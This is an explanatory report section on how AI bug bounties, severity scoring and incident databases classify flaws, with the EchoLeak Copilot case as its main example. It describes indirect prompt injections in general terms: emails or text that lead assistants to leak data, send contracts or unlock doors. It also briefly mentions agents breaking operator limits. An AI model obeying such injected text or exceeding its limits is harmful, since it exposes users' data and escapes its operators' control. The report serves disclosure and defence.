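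### Vulnerabilities, flaws and incidents

General definitions of a vulnerability cover almost any weakness in a system. People who handle reports need narrower terms:

- A flaw is any way in which a system falls short of what it should do.
- A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to break the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- An incident is an event that causes harm or puts a system in immediate danger.

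If the office assistant often gives customers the wrong renewal date, it has a flaw. It has a vulnerability if a stranger's email can make it send out a contract, even if no stranger has ever tried. When a contract goes out, the company has an incident, whether an attacker or the assistant's own mistake caused it. Bug bounties mostly deal with vulnerabilities that have not yet led to an incident. Incident databases record events, and the people who report them may not know which weakness caused them.

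### What the companies pay for

Google began paying for bug reports about generative AI in 2023 and opened a separate bug bounty programme for AI in October 2025. The highest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data leaks. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, which Google asks people to report through the feedback buttons in its products.

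Google excludes prompt injection when people inject instructions into their own sessions, but pays for injections that harm someone else. Its examples of qualifying bugs, listed in *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that gets Google Home to unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email.

Microsoft makes a similar distinction. In August 2023, it added AI to its "bug bar", the public scale it uses to rate reports (Microsoft, 2023). It rates the severity of a prompt injection by its effect on security, and assesses problems with the content of answers separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Its bounty for the Copilot assistant pays from $100 to $30,000, and each report must demonstrate an effect on security.

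GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, lists prompt injection among the submissions ineligible for a reward. To qualify, a report about its coding agent must show that the agent reached something outside the project it was working on or that its changes skipped a required review, not just that an injection made the agent behave strangely.

OpenAI runs two public bounty programmes. The security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, and in November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum payment to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The safety bounty, introduced in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It pays up to $7,500 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

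| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text hijacks someone's assistant and leaks their data | AI bounty | Vulnerability, rated by its effect on security | Safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time |
| A user reaches data or features beyond their permissions | AI bounty, if an AI product is involved | Vulnerability, if the report shows an effect on security | Security bounty |
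| A user jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session | Feedback button | Content problem, assessed separately | Neither public bounty, but sometimes a private one |

OpenAI classifies the hijacked assistant as a safety issue, although it is a security failure under both Lin and colleagues' definitions and Qi and colleagues'. The label matters less because OpenAI's two teams can pass reports to each other. But researchers still have a reason to care which team keeps a report, since one team's maximum reward is more than 20 times the other's.

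### The dispute over jailbreaks

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounties. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so a complete fix may be impossible.

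OpenAI's reason was similar. In 2024, its security bounty rules stated that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI took reports of these issues through a separate form, without payment, so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

These arguments are mostly about what is worth paying a bounty for. A company could agree with Qi and colleagues that every jailbreak is a security failure and still refuse to pay for each one. If it paid $5,000 per jailbreak and a researcher submitted 200 variations on the same role-play, it would owe $1 million and might have learned about only one weakness.

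Researchers have pressed for broader rules. Brown and Jaycox summarised the feedback to Google as "do more", accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, and planned grants for selected researchers to study them. Microsoft disagreed more sharply with a researcher named Russell, who reported several behaviours in Copilot as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that the behaviours crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave no unauthorised access to data. Russell counted any manipulation of the AI beyond its intended limits as a security concern.

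Microsoft's test is easier to apply consistently, but it depends on the boundaries Microsoft has defined. If a company does not treat its hidden system prompt as a secret, extracting the prompt cannot be a vulnerability, even if the developer who wrote it expected it to stay hidden.

The argument that a user affects only their own session is also weak for the worst cases. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a biological weapon could harm thousands of other people.

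OpenAI pays for jailbreaks of this kind in separate campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden questions about weapons. The OpenAI contest had one model, a fixed list of questions and a first prize, which avoided much of the trouble Google described with judging harm and duplicates. But the number of possible jailbreaks was still unlimited, so a winning prompt showed that the guardrail could fail but not how to fix it permanently.

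### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial product similar to the office assistant, and it answers questions using a customer's own messages and documents. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use a prompt injection to extract data through Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Aim called the weakness EchoLeak.

Microsoft handled the Copilot vulnerability like any other serious one. It reserved an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives those dates and Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability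 enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in real attacks.

The record also needed a category from the standard list of software weaknesses. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, classifies the flaw as "command injection", a category much older than language models. A later copy at GCVE uses the broader category "injection". Aim proposed a new category, "LLM scope violation", for cases where a model leaks privileged data without the user intending it. The old categories let existing databases and tools handle the record, but readers may take the flaw for one that programmers know how to remove completely.

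EchoLeak was a vulnerability with no known incident. It easily qualified as a vulnerability because it exposed other people's data, a clear security effect that Microsoft could rate. If the same injection had only made Copilot rude to its user, Microsoft would probably have treated it as a content problem.

### Reproducing and fixing a fault

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often involve probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Part of the usual process still works well, in which a researcher reports a fault privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. Google requires this of anyone who wants a reward, but Brown and Jaycox add that the reward does not buy the researcher's silence.

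Reproducing the fault is harder because the same input may produce different answers, and a fault can disappear and return as the developer adjusts the model. When Google's staff cannot reproduce a report, they may not know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

If an attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it work. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300 attempts. OpenAI avoids this problem by requiring that a hijacking work at least half the time, so five attempts give a 97 percent chance of seeing it succeed. But an attacker who sent 1,000 emails with the weaker attack could still expect about ten successes. The threshold saves staff time but excludes some attacks that would be worth using.

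Fixes can be easier to deliver for AI systems than for ordinary software. Microsoft protected every Copilot customer at once by changing its servers, whereas a company that sells installed programs has to wait for customers to update them. Developers who publish their models' weights are worse off, because they cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

Blocking one route by which a language model leaked data may also leave others open, whereas a parameterised query fixes a database fault permanently. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Willison (2025) wrote that attacks of this type had already appeared in a dozen products. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that researchers at the security firm Varonis later found another way to get Copilot to leak data, CVE-2026-24301, which Microsoft also patched on its servers.

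Before closing a report, the company should therefore add the reported attack and variations on it to the tests it repeats after each change.

### Scoring severity

Microsoft's 9.3 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to decide what to repair first. Whoever scores a vulnerability answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. The answers for EchoLeak were:

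| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity |
| What permissions does the attacker need? | None |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No |
| Can the damage spread beyond the faulty component? | Yes |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High |
| How much integrity is lost? | Low |
| How much availability is lost? | None |

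The first four answers give a value of 3.887 for how easily someone could exploit the fault, and the last three give 4.717 for its impact. CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08 when damage can spread beyond the faulty component:

1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

If the damage could not have spread, the score would have been 8.2, which counts as "high" rather than "critical". Changing only the attack's complexity from low to high would have given 7.5. CVSS has no complexity rating between low and high and does not measure how often an attack works, so a scorer has to choose one of those two ratings for an attack that succeeds in one attempt out of 20.

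Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, argues that CVSS suits AI security faults but not AI safety problems. If a prompt injection gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order, CVSS can score the loss of confidentiality. If the chatbot gives biased or misleading advice, the harm is to people, the company's reputation or its legal position, which none of CVSS's eight base metrics measures.

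OWASP has been developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In an early version that Adversa AI describes, the scorer combines basic measures such as the attack's complexity with measures specific to AI and measures of impact, then adjusts the result for how developed the attack is and whether a fix exists. The final score is a number from 0 to 10. Starlog lists factors including the model's resistance to attack, the sensitivity of its data, ethical implications such as bias, and the importance of the decisions it affects. An error in medical diagnosis would therefore score higher than the same kind of error in film recommendations.

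A single score for both safety and security can hide which kind of problem it describes. If the score were an average of security and social harm ratings, a data leak rated 9 for security and 3 for social harm would score 6, and so would a biased hiring tool rated 3 and 9. The two problems need different teams and remedies, which the shared score does not show. Ethical harm is also harder to rate consistently than whether an attacker needs a password. Companies that use such a score should publish the separate ratings alongside it.

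### What an incident record should contain

Researchers and governments also want records of what has gone wrong. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the public AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The OECD has developed a common framework for such records, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it.

The post on the OECD's website that treats security as a subgroup of safety argues that this framework leaves out information that security teams need. It compares two camera failures. In one, a facial recognition system keeps failing to recognise people with certain features as human. In the other, people alter their faces to become invisible to a home security camera. A record of the harm may be enough to start work on the first failure. For the second, defenders also need to know how easily people can copy the trick,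 how many already know it, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its parts.

Some of that information can help attackers. Publishing a weakness mainly helps defenders if attackers already know about it, but if few people know, the post favours keeping it secret until the affected companies have repaired their systems. Accidents can usually be reported more openly, because other users of the same product can learn from them and there is no attacker to inform.

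One of the post's examples of an accident shows that the two kinds of record can be hard to separate. A British traffic camera mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated driver. Anyone who reads the record of this accident learns that wearing a printed shirt might get someone else fined.

The contributors propose two remedies:

- Extend the framework with extra fields, such as the type of vulnerability, that reporters must fill in only for security incidents.
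- Mark security incidents in the common framework and handle them through a separate process that remains compatible with it.

The second remedy makes it easier to keep secrets, but it depends on someone recognising a security incident at the start. When the office assistant sends out a contract, the company may not know for days whether a stranger's email caused it. The contributors therefore want a clear way to turn a safety report into a security report. Extra fields would suit such a case better, since the company could add them to the existing record, provided the database could keep them confidential.

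A forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, will set out data elements for reporting AI incidents. According to NIST, its developers have compared systems from both security and safety, including the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities and American databases of faulty medical devices.

### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing incidents into two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", an attacker compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. In an "AI-induced incident", an AI system causes harm in some other way, through misuse or malfunction.

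The customer who writes phishing emails with a chatbot clearly belongs in the second category, misuse. Other boundaries are less obvious. Raunak and Cihon count stealing a model as an attack on AI, but training an uncensored copy on a model's answers as misuse. When an agent breaks its operator's limits with no attacker involved and no harm done, the incident fits neither category well. The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October covers that case.

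NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Another presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments from formal notification of an authority after an incident. A developer could take part in the exchange without having a duty to report any particular incident.

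NIST published its account of the workshop as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report identifies these areas for further work: NIST's guidelines on responding to incidents, resources to help model developers prepare, monitoring and evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

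The last gap hardly mattered for EchoLeak, because Microsoft ran the product and could investigate, fix and announce the fault itself. The company with the office assistant has a harder task. Its staff know which contract was sent out and whom the loss affects, but the supplier may hold the record of what the assistant read and which tools it used, and only the model's maker can tell whether other customers have had the same problem. If their agreements do not specify who keeps the evidence and who must warn whom, each may wait for another to act.

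The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA fills part of this gap. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All three are voluntary, and the agencies say these practices may also apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents.
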